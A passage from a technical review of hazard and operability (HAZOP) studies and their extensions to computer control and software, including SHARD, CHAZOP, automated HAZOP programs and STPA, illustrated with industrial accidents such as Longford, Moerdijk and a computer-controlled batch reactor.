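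The contractors agreed less often on how bad the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common, and in two cases one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Caseley and colleagues found good reasons for most of the differences. For example, one design used more toxic materials than the other.

Capture-recapture only works if the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team missed as one it found. In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others. If both teams list the easy ones, their lists will be similar, and the estimate of missed hazards will be low even if neither team noticed the difficult ones.

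### Crawley's formula

A similar assumption lies behind a rough calculation by Crawley. He notes that some problems come up at least twice in a HAZOP, under different guide words, so a team that misses one the first time may notice it the second. If S is the chance of success each time and F is the chance of failure, the possible results are:

(S + F)² = S² + 2SF + F² = 1

Crawley does not give a value for S. If it is 0.9, close to the coverage in Suokas's trials, then F is 0.1. The team notices the problem both times in 81% of cases, once in 18%, and not at all in 1%. It would miss two out of 200 problems, compared with 20 if each came up only once.

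The calculation assumes that the two chances are independent, but the same people are looking at the same drawing both times. A team that does not know excess B is dangerous will miss the explosion under both "no flow" and "less flow" on the line that carries A, and adding more guide words would not help.

Suppose that 5% of problems are completely invisible to the team because of a gap in its knowledge or its documents, and that the average chance of missing a problem on one look is still 10%. The chance of missing each of the other problems must then be about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. After two looks, the share missed is:

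0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

The team now misses about 5% of problems instead of 1%, or more than ten out of 200. Further looks hardly help, because the invisible 5% remain. In general, the share missed after two looks is F² plus the variance, across problems, in the chance of missing each one. Crawley's formula is right only if that variance is zero, which means every problem is equally easy to miss.

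It is therefore better to follow a HAZOP with a different kind of study than to repeat it. If the Danish team had found 35% of the hazards in one HAZOP and an equally good, fully independent team had done another, the two teams together would have found about 58%. Action error analysis raised the total to 99% because it used the written procedure, which the HAZOP team had not seen.

### Equipment that the drawing does not describe

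Crawley gives three examples of problems that were missed, or might have been. The first was on a refrigeration system, where a drain was meant to let oil out of a vessel. A spring-loaded non-return valve was supposed to keep air out, but its spring was much stronger than the pressure pushing it open, so no oil could leave. The piping and instrumentation diagram had only the symbol for a non-return valve, which did not show its type.

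The second was another non-return valve, 1.2 metres across, at the inlet to a propylene compressor. As the propylene cooled from −35°C to −40°C, the valve began to close and the compressor needed more power. Engineers used gamma rays to locate the piston inside the valve. Crawley attributes the problem to a change in the stiffness of the valve's spring at low temperature.

In the third case, a short, uninsulated pipe froze on a very cold, windy night. The pipe carried moist air away from the equipment that kept a turbine's condenser under vacuum, and the vacuum failed. No HAZOP had covered this equipment, so Crawley calls the case only a "possible failure" and estimates that a team would have had about a 50% chance of foreseeing it. A similar set in the same building did not freeze.

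In the first two cases, the intent was sound, but the wrong component prevented it from being met. A HAZOP team could have asked about "no flow" through the oil drain and still accepted the valve, because they would have had to read the manufacturer's specification to check the spring. Crawley's remedy, a separate FMEA of critical equipment, makes sense for a large compressor but is less convincing for the drain, which few people would have called critical before it failed.

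### Combinations and changing conditions

A HAZOP team considers one deviation at a time, but some accidents happen only when two or more occur together. Crawley describes the collapse of a saline-water tank on an offshore platform, which investigators could not explain until they carried out a HAZOP of the system. One guide word led a team member to realise that water could collect in the tank's vent pipe and block it for a short time. If the flow into the tank also stopped during that time, the falling water would create a vacuum and crush the tank.

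Crawley thinks that a HAZOP before the accident would probably not have found this. The investigators had the advantage of knowing that the tank had collapsed, and they kept looking until they found a reason. BSI's answer to such combinations is a fault tree, but somebody first has to suspect that two deviations could coincide. Taylor and colleagues used a simpler rule: no single equipment failure or operating error should be able to cause a serious release, and where a failure seemed especially likely, the design also had to withstand a second one. The team does not have to think of every combination, but it must still judge correctly which failures are likely.

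The bias towards steady running also remains. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, says that when its HAZOPs miss an accident, it is usually because the client did not want a study of start-up, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant. It says 70–80% of major accidents happen in such non-routine periods. The firm sells these studies, so it has an interest in recommending more of them, but its explanation fits the Danish results, in which analysts found most of the hazards that HAZOP missed by going through the procedure step by step.

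The answer is to do what the Danish analysts did, but finding the time is difficult. In *How Can We Improve HAZOP, Our Old Work Horse, and Do More*, Pasman and Rogers (2016) estimate that a HAZOP of a plant occupies at least five people for one to eight weeks. That is at least 5 to 40 weeks of staff time before anybody studies a start-up, and the company may have to repeat the HAZOP every five years.

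### Teams, tiredness and unfinished actions

In a 2015 critique of HAZOP, the process-safety specialist Paul Baybutt concentrates on how teams perform. According to Pasman and Rogers, he warns that participants may become complacent, neglect afterthoughts, find the terms confusing or lose focus in a long study. They may also choose the wrong parameters or guide words, or describe the design intent incompletely. Primatech makes the last point too, and says that teams often pick parameters from a checklist without considering everything the node is supposed to do.

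These faults lie in how people apply the method, so better training could reduce them, and Baybutt proposed competence requirements for team members. But a method that works only with an excellent team will often disappoint, because the best engineers are the ones a company most needs elsewhere. Suokas's results also suggest that experience alone does not guarantee a good study.

A more modest remedy is to give the team a printed list of causes. Taylor and colleagues had earlier done a HAZOP of a larger plant, which Grindsted never built, that contained similar distillation equipment. For the items common to both designs, the earlier study recorded nine possible disturbances and led to two changes, while the later one recorded 19 and led to 12. Taylor and colleagues gave much of the credit to the list, which stimulated people's imaginations late in the day, when ideas and patience were running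 out. The second team also had the benefit of the first study, so the list may not explain all of the improvement. Kletz's warning about overlong checklists still applies, but here the list supported the guide words instead of replacing them.

A hazard can remain in a plant even after the team has identified it. During the last checks on the Danish unit, somebody noticed that a single fault in the control computer could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The analysts checked their old records and found that they had already identified the problem. But the action sheet was ambiguous, and there had been doubts about fitting a second valve because thick residue might solidify in it. Other changes had reduced the danger, and nobody had noticed that part of it remained.

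Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse a hazard again after someone proposes a solution. Recording an action and who is responsible for it may not be enough, because an engineer can honestly report an action as complete when it has solved only part of the problem. Safeguards can also stop working later. ExxonMobil repeats its hazard analyses periodically, and Kenny (2019) reports in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards* that comparisons with other companies' practice showed it needed to pay more attention to the condition of critical safeguards.

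### Longford, 1998

Esso had not carried out a HAZOP on the part of its Longford gas plant, in the Australian state of Victoria, that exploded and caught fire on 25 September 1998. The accident killed two workers and injured eight, and most of the state lost its gas supply for about two weeks.

Pumps that circulated warm oil through Gas Plant 1, the oldest of the three plants on the site, had stopped. Without the oil, a heat exchanger that was normally hot became so cold that ice formed on the outside and its steel turned brittle. When workers restarted the flow, the warm oil heated the metal suddenly and the exchanger broke open. The escaping vapour caught fire.

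Esso had carried out HAZOPs of the other two plants and had planned one of Gas Plant 1 for 1995, but never did it. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident concluded in 1999 that the failure to do a HAZOP, or any other adequate search for hazards, had contributed to it. The commission also strongly criticised the training, which had not taught operators or supervisors how dangerous it was to put warm oil into a very cold vessel.

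The guide words would have led a team from "no flow" of warm oil to "lower temperature" in the exchanger, and an engineer who knew the steel would have recognised the danger of brittleness. But the exchanger broke when the flow returned, and a team that considered only steady running might have stopped at the loss of flow. Written instructions for restarting the plant would also have helped little unless the operators received them and understood the reason for them.

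Pasman and Rogers have a category for hazards like this, which a team or company overlooks although other people know about them. Engineers knew well that steel becomes brittle when cold. ICI Australia had reviewed its old plants between 1986 and 1988, which showed that a company could do it. The case for a HAZOP at Longford is therefore strong, though nobody can be sure that a particular team would have found the whole sequence.

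### Programs that trace deviations

The cost of studies and the differences between teams led researchers to try automating HAZOP. In the late 1980s, Frank Lees and a colleague at Loughborough University wrote a rule-based program, and groups in Finland and at Purdue University in the United States soon developed others. Pasman and Rogers recount the history of these programs in *HAZOP: Our Primary Guide in the Land of Process Risks*.

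Many of these programs represent the plant as a signed directed graph, a network of variables joined by arrows. A plus sign on an arrow means that the second variable rises when the first does, and a minus sign means that it falls. On the plant that mixes A and B, part of the graph would be:

blockage in line A → (−) flow of A → (+) ratio of A to B → (−) danger of explosion

To examine "less flow", the program follows the arrows backwards to the blockage and forwards to the explosion. It then multiplies the signs to find the overall effect. Two minuses and a plus multiply to a plus, so a worse blockage means a greater danger.

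The program can identify the explosion only because somebody entered the last arrow. Without it, the program would report a low ratio of A to B and stop. Heino (1999), in *Fluid property reasoning in knowledge-based hazard identification*, regarded such gaps as a major weakness. General rules about pumps and valves don't cover what happens when particular chemicals mix. He added knowledge of fluids and reactions to two programs and found this feasible and useful.

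Industry was not convinced at the time. Heino counted HAZOP software from seven suppliers in a 1997 catalogue, and none of it identified hazards automatically. He thought the main obstacle was that the resulting studies were not correct or complete enough, though entering the plant's details also took a lot of work. Pasman and Rogers report that only about 10–30% of the scenarios produced by AutoHAZID, one of the programs Heino worked on, were correct and useful. Others claimed much better results, and the developers of a later program for batch drug plants reported saving about half the time.

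For batch plants, *An automated system for batch hazard and operability studies* describes CHECKOP, a program that also considers departures from the operating procedure.

The evidence best supports using these programs alongside a team. In *Automated HAZOP revisited*, Taylor (2017) reviewed more than thirty years of their use, including several full-scale validation studies. He concluded that combining automatic and manual analysis significantly improved the quality of a HAZOP, while the gain in efficiency was limited but worthwhile. He was assessing techniques he had spent much of his career developing. Pasman and Rogers found no trial in which several programs and human teams had studied the same plants, and thought organising one should be a priority.

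Computer programs can also use a HAZOP after the meetings end. Pasman and Rogers describe a system for an oil refinery in which researchers used the HAZOP to link control room measurements to the equipment faults that could explain them. When the air flow to one vessel fell below its safe range, the system identified the main blower as the likely cause. The example was simple, but the system gives operators information from the HAZOP, which many never see at their own plants.

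Language models can draft a HAZOP table without someone first drawing a graph or writing rules. This removes much of the preparation that limited the older programs, and a model may already contain the chemical knowledge that Heino had to add. But a plausible row can contain a cause that is impossible on the plant being studied, or a safeguard that does not exist. A fair trial would need both of the measures that Taylor and colleagues used in 1982, the share of known hazards that the draft includes and the share of its entries that prove to be real. It should also use a plant whose HAZOP has never been published, because the model could otherwise repeat an answer from its training data.

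The team still has to supply what the documents leave out, whichever kind of program produces the draft. In 1997 Kletz was impressed by Purdue's results but warned that a serious hazard may depend on a condition that a team member knows about but the diagram does not show. In Lihou's offshore study, for example, staff probably left the unlabelled valve open.

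## Adapting the method to computers and software

### A batch reactor under computer control

In the early 1980s, Kletz described an accident at a computer-controlled batch reactor. The computer fed catalyst to the reactor and set the flow of cooling water that removed the reaction's heat. The plant's staff had told the programmers that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every controlled variable as it was. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it kept the flow low, as instructed, while the reaction got under way. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents through the relief valve.

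The rule was wrong for a batch plant, even though the computer was working and the programmers had written what the staff asked for. Leaving everything alone is often a sensible first response on a continuous plant in steady running, but in a batch the right amount of cooling changes from minute to minute. The rule was also ambiguous, since the staff may have wanted a steady reactor temperature, which would have required more water.

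A team working only from the piping and instrumentation diagram would probably have missed this. The diagram would have shown a temperature sensor, a symbol for the computer and a line to the water valve, but not the rule about alarms or the order of the computer's actions. For "less flow" of cooling water, the team would have considered a blocked pipe, a stuck valve and a failed computer. It might then have asked for an independent high-temperature trip, which could have prevented or limited the accident. But it would have had no reason to suspect that a working computer would hold the water back when cooling was most needed. The gearbox belonged to a different node, and no line on the diagram connected its oil level to the cooling water.

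To find the danger, the team needed to see the program's rules and ask what each alarm would do at each stage of the batch. Some engineers therefore extended the plant study to include the control system. Others applied guide words to the software design itself.

### Studies of the control system

Process plants had long relied on relief valves and electrical relays for protection. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), issued a small booklet on microprocessors in industry in 1981 and fuller guidelines on programmable electronic systems in 1987 (Brazendale, 1995). That same year, Margetts's *Procedures for the Safety Assessment of Programmable Logic Controllers* showed how a team could apply HAZOP to the control logic of these small industrial computers, which read switches and sensors and operate valves and motors.

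His example was also a batch reactor. If the reaction ran out of control, the controller opened a valve in the base of the vessel and dropped the contents into a tank of cold water. A bursting disc gave backup protection. Margetts wanted the engineers to first write out every operation and a plan stating when each one should happen, because an analyst who lists only the actions can overlook the difficulty of timing them. Three or four people would then go through the program's flow chart step by step with the guide words. He suggested a team of the process engineer, the instrument engineer, the plant manager and the control engineer who had specified the logic.

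When Margetts applied the guide words to temperature, he found that the program checked whether the reactor was too hot but not how quickly it was heating up, which would have given an earlier warning. He recommended extra software to calculate the rate of rise and trigger an alarm and a trip. He also added questions that a team studying pipes would not normally ask. For each measurement, a team should consider the effect of a reading that is zero, at full scale, wrong or drifting. For each output, it should ask whether the controller needs to check that the valve has moved.

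Margetts also made the emergency action depend on the stage of the batch. During filling or emptying, the controller should abandon the sequence and move the valves to their safe positions. During the reaction, it should prompt the operator with alarms and stop the reaction if the temperature, pressure or level passed a safe limit. A team that decided these actions stage by stage would have had a good chance of noticing the problem with the rule in Kletz's accident. However, Margetts demonstrated the procedure on a system he chose himself and did not test how much such a team would miss.

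People came to call this kind of study CHAZOP, for computer hazard and operability study, but the name covers rather different methods. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a University of York doctoral thesis, Pumfrey (1999) describes ICI's version as a checklist compiled from the company's own database of incidents and accidents. From 1988, ICI staff applied it to all new programmable controllers and computerised controls on the company's sites. The questions covered matters such as the power supply and control of the code. Pumfrey considered them too general for analysing computer safety. They could still catch a problem such as a shared power supply, which a team going through one signal at a time might overlook.

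Andow wrote guidance on HAZOP for computer-controlled plants in a 1991 report for the HSE, before the 1992 paper by Earthy that Pumfrey credits as the first, outside ICI, to suggest adapting HAZOP to computers. Burns and Pitblado soon proposed three linked studies: a conventional HAZOP of the plant, one of the control system using "no", "more", "less" and "wrong", and one of the operators' information and actions. Pumfrey objected that they intended these studies for an early stage of design but required documents, such as the controller's program, that would not exist until later.

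The third edition of *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice* offers a choice between an "enhanced" HAZOP and a CHAZOP, which is a full examination of the computer system. Its chapter *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study* describes both and explains why an earlier hazard study, the second in ICI's series, has to come first. This choice lets a company match the effort to the danger, but somebody must judge the danger before the detailed study begins.

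### From pipes to data flows

A control system on a chemical plant still has vessels and valves around it, but for software in an aircraft or a ship, engineers needed a substitute for the pipe. They used the data flow diagram, which shows a program's functions as boxes or bubbles and the information passing between them as arrows. Each arrow becomes a node, whose design intent is to deliver a particular piece of information with the right value at the right time.

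McDermid and Pumfrey at York built the SHARD method (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) on this idea, mostly between 1994 and 1996. Its five guide words come from research on how computers fail rather than from ICI's list.

- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when none should.
- Early: it arrives too soon, by the clock or relative to some other event.
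- Late: it arrives too late, in either sense.
- Value: it arrives with the wrong content.

"Omission" is close to "no", and "commission" is close to one meaning of "as well as". "Value" covers much of "more", "less", "part of" and "other than". "Reverse" has no direct counterpart, presumably because a signal from a sensor doesn't flow backwards.

The analysts first make sure they understand the design, including how it should behave during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from errors. They choose a flow, describe its intended behaviour and check whether that behaviour is itself safe. They then apply each guide word, look for the causes and effects of each deviation, and record any means of detecting it or limiting the harm. If a deviation has a plausible cause and a dangerous effect that the design does not deal with, they recommend a change.

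SHARD gives more help with causes than an ordinary list of guide words. A "primary" cause is a failure in the flow itself, such as a broken cable or a fault in the program that sends the data. A "secondary" cause lies elsewhere, for example in an incorrect input to that program. With a "command" cause, the flow works properly but receives the wrong instruction. The cooling water in Kletz's accident stayed low because of a command cause.

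The analysts also work backwards from the outputs, such as the signal to a valve, because a computer can contribute to an accident only through its outputs. If an output can do no harm, the flows that lead only to that output need little attention. Pumfrey found this much quicker than working forwards from the inputs, where analysts had to follow every deviation through the whole system before they knew whether it mattered.

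Britain's Ministry of Defence was developing its own method at the same time. A draft of its general safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, had named HAZOP as a technique the ministry could require on defence projects, but suppliers had no suitable guidance on using it for computers. The ministry set up a panel from the military and related industries, then hired the consultancy Cambridge Consultants. This work produced Interim Defence Standard 00-58, on HAZOP for systems containing programmable electronics.

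The standard and SHARD influenced each other, since Pumfrey commented on the standard's drafts and tried out its recommended team procedure. They still differed mainly in their guide words and in the team. The standard expected a full team throughout, while SHARD allowed one or two analysts to do the detailed work. The standard also recommended working from inputs to outputs, the opposite of SHARD's order. Redmill, Chudleigh and Catmur, the standard's main writers, expanded on it in *System Safety: HAZOP and Software HAZOP* (1999). Pumfrey says that the book answers some criticisms of the standard and accepts SHARD's guide words as an alternative.

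Standard 00-58 gave non-mandatory guidance and has probably lapsed. The Ministry of Defence covers HAZOP in its online safety guidance, where it asks for a sequence flow chart when a computer controls a batch process. The chart must specify every step and define the state of the process at each one. For the reactor in Kletz's accident, such a chart would have shown that adding the catalyst and increasing the cooling were separate steps, and that an alarm could occur between them.

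### One temperature signal under five guide words

Suppose a batch reactor sends its temperature to a cooling controller. The intent is to deliver one reading a second, accurate to within 1°C and no more than a second old. The controller uses the readings to set the water valve and calculate how fast the temperature is rising. If no new reading arrives, it keeps using the last one. The details are invented, but the guide words and the form of the table follow SHARD.

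| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Readings stop | Broken cable, or the program that sends them has halted | The controller keeps using an old temperature, and the water stays low as the reaction heats up | After three missed readings, sound an alarm and open the water valve |
| Commission | An extra, false reading arrives | Somebody has left a maintenance test running, which sends 20°C | The controller closes the water valve during the reaction | Make the test impossible during a batch |
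| Early | A reading arrives half a second after the last one | Another program delayed the previous reading | The calculated rate of rise is briefly half the true rate | Attach the time of measurement to each reading |
| Late | Readings arrive two minutes old | Backlog on the data link | If the reactor is heating at 5°C a minute, the controller's figure is 10°C too low | Treat old readings as missing |
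| Value | Readings are 10°C too low | The sensor has drifted | Too little water; any alarm that uses the same sensor also comes late | Fit a second sensor and compare the two |

The omission is dangerous because the controller keeps running as if nothing were wrong. Pumfrey describes two common ways for programs to exchange data. In one, the receiving program can read the latest value at any time, so it never has to wait but may read old data. In the other, it cannot proceed until new data arrives. Switching from the first to the second would not solve the problem, because a controller waiting for a reading would leave the valve where it was. In both cases, a missing temperature reading leads to a wrong valve position, and the team has to trace the deviation from one to the other.

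"Value" needs more than one row in a real study. A reading of zero should be easy to detect, because the reactor cannot cool that far in a second. Slow drift is harder to detect, because each reading looks reasonable. SHARD originally had separate guide words for detectable and undetectable errors of value. Pumfrey merged them after finding that any kind of deviation might or might not be detectable, so it was better to record detection in its own column.

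The recommendations can create hazards too. Opening the water valve after three missed readings could cool the reactor too much early in a batch, which may slow the reaction and let unreacted material build up. If the reactor later warms, the material may react all at once. The team would need a chemist to say whether this could happen, and the computer specialists might not think to ask.

The team would not find the cause of Kletz's accident in any of these five rows, because the temperature signal could have been correct. They would have to examine the signal from the controller to the water valve, which SHARD analysts would normally study first. "Omission" on that signal means that the valve receives no new instruction. One possible cause is the rule that freezes everything when an alarm sounds, but the team could identify it only if the description of the system includes that rule.

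### What happened in the trials

Pumfrey reports four main trials of SHARD and several smaller ones. The last row of the table describes the most important of the smaller trials. Most of the industrial trials took place in British Aerospace companies.

| System | Analysts | Amount of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control on a frigate | Pumfrey and two engineers | About 70 entries on 15 pages; never finished | Mostly questions about an older, poorly documented design |
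| Aircraft test and maintenance computer | Team of five | Seven data flows in two days | Confirmed a suspected hazard missing from the earlier analysis |
| Computer-assisted car brakes | Two researchers | 73 deviations on nine flows in about 300 hours | Substantial flaws in the proposed design, followed by a redesign |
| Interlock to stop two missiles on a ship from firing together | Mainly two company engineers | Two flows on the first day; total not given | Quickly identified weak points the company already suspected; report recommended adopting SHARD |
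| Partly completed aircraft system | Company engineer | Cost under 1/25 of the later redevelopment | Found a problem that the project team had missed until it tested the equipment |

The aircraft computer provides the best comparison with another method. The company had already completed a functional failure analysis, in which analysts consider what would happen if each function were absent, occurred when it was not wanted, or went wrong. For the few flows the team examined, SHARD identified all the safety-related failures in the earlier analysis and showed more clearly how they spread. But some of the team had worked on that analysis, so they already knew its conclusions. The team thought SHARD would cost substantially more than functional failure analysis, even once they had solved its early problems.

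The team spent much of its time on difficulties that a chemical engineer would recognise. Only two members could read the design notation fluently. For many questions, nobody present had the answer, so the team made assumptions that sometimes proved inappropriate. A rather bullish users' representative confronted a reserved designer, and Pumfrey, who was leading the study, was an outsider and the youngest person there. The team also argued over and kept revising the detailed table of guide words it had drawn up for each type of data. Members said afterwards that they would have preferred a few general words to start the discussion, but not ICI's original list, which they considered less relevant and longer than necessary.

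Pumfrey concluded that a full team suits the early, high-level study of a system but wastes time on detailed software design, where much of the work is repetitive. In the study of the brakes, two people did better, one who knew cars and one who knew computer systems with several processors. When either worked alone, progress per hour fell, partly because they ran out of ideas and doubted what they had written. This fits Kletz's belief in "the conflict of minds", though it suggests two people may be enough.

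The figure of 1/25 is an unreliable guide to what a company would save, because it comes from a single trial that happened to uncover an expensive problem. Pumfrey himself calls the figures distorted. In the same trial, SHARD cost roughly as much as functional failure analysis, which contradicts the team that studied the aircraft computer. Differences in team size may explain this, since the aircraft computer study occupied five people at a time.

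In 1982 the Danish researchers had counted the hazards that HAZOP missed, but nobody did this in the SHARD trials. Pumfrey explains that a fair comparison would mean running a whole development project twice, and that accidents are too rare to show which method works better. By 1999 at least two companies had provisionally recommended SHARD, but nobody had used it on a live project. The trials show that engineers can find real problems by applying guide words to software, but they give little idea of how complete the results are.

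### Intents and flows in software

HAZOP needs a system that divides into parts, each with an intent that someone can state. Conventional software meets this condition quite well. Its designers decide what each value should mean and when it should arrive, and a data flow diagram shows where information goes, much as a piping diagram does for a liquid. By contrast, nobody writes out the behaviour of a component fitted to data.

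In practice the documents may be poor. The designers of the aircraft computer used a drawing tool that allowed only a limited number of arrows at each box, so they split some functions across several boxes. The team learned almost nothing from studying these artificial pieces. On the frigate, staff had recorded little of the reasoning behind the old gun control system. The guide words still prompted useful questions about it, which suggests that a study is hindered less when the design intent is missing than when the documents misrepresent it.

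A more serious problem is that programs can affect one another where the diagram has no arrow. Two programs on the same processor compete for time, which the operating system shares out, and one may overwrite memory that the other needs. Pumfrey learned from the car brakes that he could not analyse the application software separately from the hardware and the operating system, as he had first assumed. The brakes' three processors voted on some critical information, and several safety features depended on exact timing.

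The two researchers recorded these causes but left them for other specialists to investigate. Pumfrey then developed a second method, LISA (Low-level Interaction Safety Analysis), in which analysts go through the resources that programs share and look for ways each could fail. BAe's military aircraft business used it on a live cockpit system project, but Pumfrey knew of no other project that had adopted it. Practitioners can therefore look for hidden connections, but this requires another study by people who know the hardware in detail.

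### Faults without wear

Engineers can estimate how often a type of pump will fail as it wears out, but software does not wear out. A program that does the wrong thing in certain circumstances will do so whenever they arise, and the fault has been there since somebody wrote or changed the program. Pumfrey points out that when a data flow comes from software and the fault lies in that software, the cause is always a mistake in design or coding.

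This undermines the usual calculations of risk. The earlier calculation for materials A and B assumed that the two trips failed independently. If both ran the same program and all their failures came from the same fault in it, they would fail together as often as either fails alone, and the explosion would happen once a century instead of once in 10,000 years. In 2014, a latent software fault shut down a main flight-data computer at NATS, the British air traffic control company. The backup ran identical software and shut down too, affecting up to 1,900 flights.

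A team can find such a weakness in a guide word study by treating "both trips fail" as a deviation and asking what the two trips have in common. But the team cannot easily decide which software failures are credible. A non-return valve can stick open or shut, but a faulty program might produce almost any output. If the team accepts every deviation as possible, the designers may add so much protection that the system becomes more complicated and perhaps less safe. SHARD requires analysts to keep only deviations with a plausible cause. This saves work but relies on their ability to imagine mistakes that the programmers did not notice.

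Margetts preferred to rely on experience where he could. He thought engineers would come to trust the basic software supplied with a controller as thousands of users ran it, but that each plant's own program would always need separate testing. He also accepted that hard-wired logic might sometimes be better. These precautions are sensible, although long use in ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how software will handle a rare combination of conditions that no user has yet met.

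### Too many states and sudden changes

Margetts considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to test every combination of a controller's inputs and outputs at every step of its program. For example, twenty switches that can each be on or off have 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about a million. If the program has ten steps, there are about ten million cases, and testing one every second would take four months. This count leaves out continuous measurements and the order of events.

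Some methods try to cover all the states. A Petri net represents a system as a set of conditions and the events that change them, so analysts can trace which combinations are reachable. Pumfrey cites a simplified level crossing that produced 13 states, two of them hazardous because the train was on the crossing with the gates up. He says the work becomes extremely expensive for anything much larger. With software fault trees, analysts start from a dangerous output and trace the code backwards. This has revealed unexpected failures in a program of about 1,250 lines, but the trees also grow quickly and handle loops badly.

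HAZOP limits the number of questions by asking about kinds of deviation instead of every possible state. The braking system had 73 deviations across nine flows, or about eight per flow. This approach treats many states as if they were alike, but the accident Kletz described happened because two moments in a batch were different. Analysts can examine each operating stage separately, as batch teams do, but this increases the number of questions. Engineers in the missile study had a similar problem because they had to consider many possible orders of messages. They simplified the task by describing each wrong order as a set of omissions and commissions.

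Software also responds abruptly to small changes. A slightly narrower pipe carries slightly less water, but if a programmer types "less than" instead of "greater than", the controller may shut the cooling valve when the reactor is hot. An engineer reviewing a changed pipe can often limit the review to neighbouring equipment, but a changed line of code may affect every function that uses the result.

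Such changes are also cheap to make, which Margetts listed among the disadvantages of programmable controllers. He proposed that staff describe each change on a form, that the group that had studied the logic approve it, and that the change be tested before use. Operators could learn how the program worked by helping to test it on a simple simulator made of switches, lights and voltmeters. His form resembles the one Kletz offered for plant modifications, but it does not by itself show how far the effects of a change might spread.

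The braking study lacked firm version control. The two researchers found serious flaws in the first design and tried to continue the analysis as though the designers had already corrected them. The result matched no version of the design and sometimes contradicted itself, and they repeated much of the work at least twice. Afterwards, Pumfrey's rule was to tie each analysis to one frozen version and to check anything copied into the next. That rule is harder to follow for software updated weekly than for a plant modified a few times a year.

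### When the specification is wrong

Pumfrey writes that for many years engineers treated computer safety as a matter of correctness. They worked out the safety requirements for the whole system, and programmers had to satisfy them. Kletz's reactor shows the flaw in this approach, because its program correctly carried out a dangerous requirement. Pearson (1992) reports that when inspectors later assessed computer-based control and protection systems in the process industries, inadequate design and specification were one cause for concern.

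Broomfield (1997), in *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded soon after take-off in June 1996. He attributes the loss to a design fault that entered the software when the system was conceived, and to a failure to test the software under relevant conditions. Comparing a program with its specification cannot reveal such a design fault, because the program matches the specification.

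This is a difficulty for any method that defines a hazard as a departure from intent. SHARD addresses it by having analysts examine the intended behaviour before they use any guide words. Pumfrey tells them to judge safety against the system's real purpose, because the specification "may itself be faulty". He also has them ask about error recovery and other unusual conditions, a category that includes the alarm rule at Kletz's reactor. But he gives no guide words for this step. It works when somebody in the room understands both the process and the program, and at the reactor the chemists probably understood one and the programmers the other.

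Broomfield tried to make the search more systematic. He used method study, the source of critical examination, to look for patterns in more than 300 incidents involving computers. His procedure, HAZAPS, starts with the hazards of the whole system and uses fault trees to derive the safety requirements. Analysts then turn each requirement into a sequence of tasks and examine it with questions based on HAZOP and FMEA, so that they can correct the requirements before anyone writes the program.

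He applied HAZAPS to a printing machine and to the disinfection system of a water treatment plant, and judged it effective. He also acknowledged that the initial analysis of the system is difficult and that he had not shown his set of questions to be complete. Analysts can start from past incidents, but they may still overlook a new kind of mistake, which was the old objection to checklists.

Practitioners' best answer to a faulty specification is therefore to study the plant first and then the computer, with some of the same people at both meetings. They can then ask whether a program that does exactly what its specification requires could still cause the dangerous conditions found in the plant study, such as too little cooling just after the catalyst goes in. STPA, a later method, starts from a similar question.

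## The objection that accidents arise from interactions

### Accidents in which every part works

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, although its safety devices had worked as designed. Staff had just replaced the catalyst pellets and were warming the reactor with a liquid, ethylbenzene. Everybody believed the two could not react. Tests had once shown this, but the composition of the pellets had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The pellets and liquid reacted, and gas built up. Meanwhile, liquid rose too high in a separation vessel, so an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it.

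Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analyses the accident in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). She argues that the older methods, including HAZOP, assume that accidents come from failed components or from deviations that lead to failures. But parts that all work as intended can still combine to cause an accident, and a team that checks each part for faults may find none. Her *STPA Primer* calls these "component interaction accidents". Kletz's batch reactor, whose computer did what the staff had asked for, is another example.

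The objection is more damaging to FMEA than to HAZOP. A HAZOP team starts from a deviation such as "more pressure" rather than from a broken part, so it can find causes in which nothing has broken. Leveson accepts that HAZOP covers deviations as well as failures, and she calls it very powerful. At Moerdijk, a team that asked about "more level" in the separation vessel could have found that the automatic system would trap the gas. It would have had more trouble foreseeing how much gas there could be, because nobody at the plant knew that the new pellets were reactive. The same team would not have known this using Leveson's method either. To address such gaps, she recommends recording the assumptions behind an analysis and checking them whenever something changes, which could have led somebody to test the pellets again.

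HAZOP has more difficulty when the intended behaviour is itself unsafe. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) gives the example of a fictional missile defence system modelled on a real one. The system enables firing when operators enter a "weapons free" command and there is at least one active track, a radar contact that may be a missile. A track becomes inactive after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact, or after a confirmed interception. Operators can switch off any of these rules, and if they switch off all three, old tracks stay active forever. A "weapons free" command entered by mistake will then enable firing even when there is nothing to shoot at.

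Leveson thinks that existing methods would mostly miss such a case. A HAZOP team might find it, depending on how the team stated the intent. The software satisfies its specification, so a team that used the specification as the intent would find no deviation. If the team instead wrote "enable firing only when there is a threat", it would have a deviation to investigate, although it would still have to think of the three switches.

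### How STPA works

Leveson's alternative is STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using its process model, which represents the current state of the process. If the model is wrong, even a controller that works perfectly can send a dangerous command.

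Thomas (2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft landing. The legs vibrate as they unfold, and the computer receives a signal that the craft has touched down. The computer's process model now shows the craft on the ground, so it switches off the thrusters and the craft falls.

An STPA study has four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or damage to equipment, and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to those losses.
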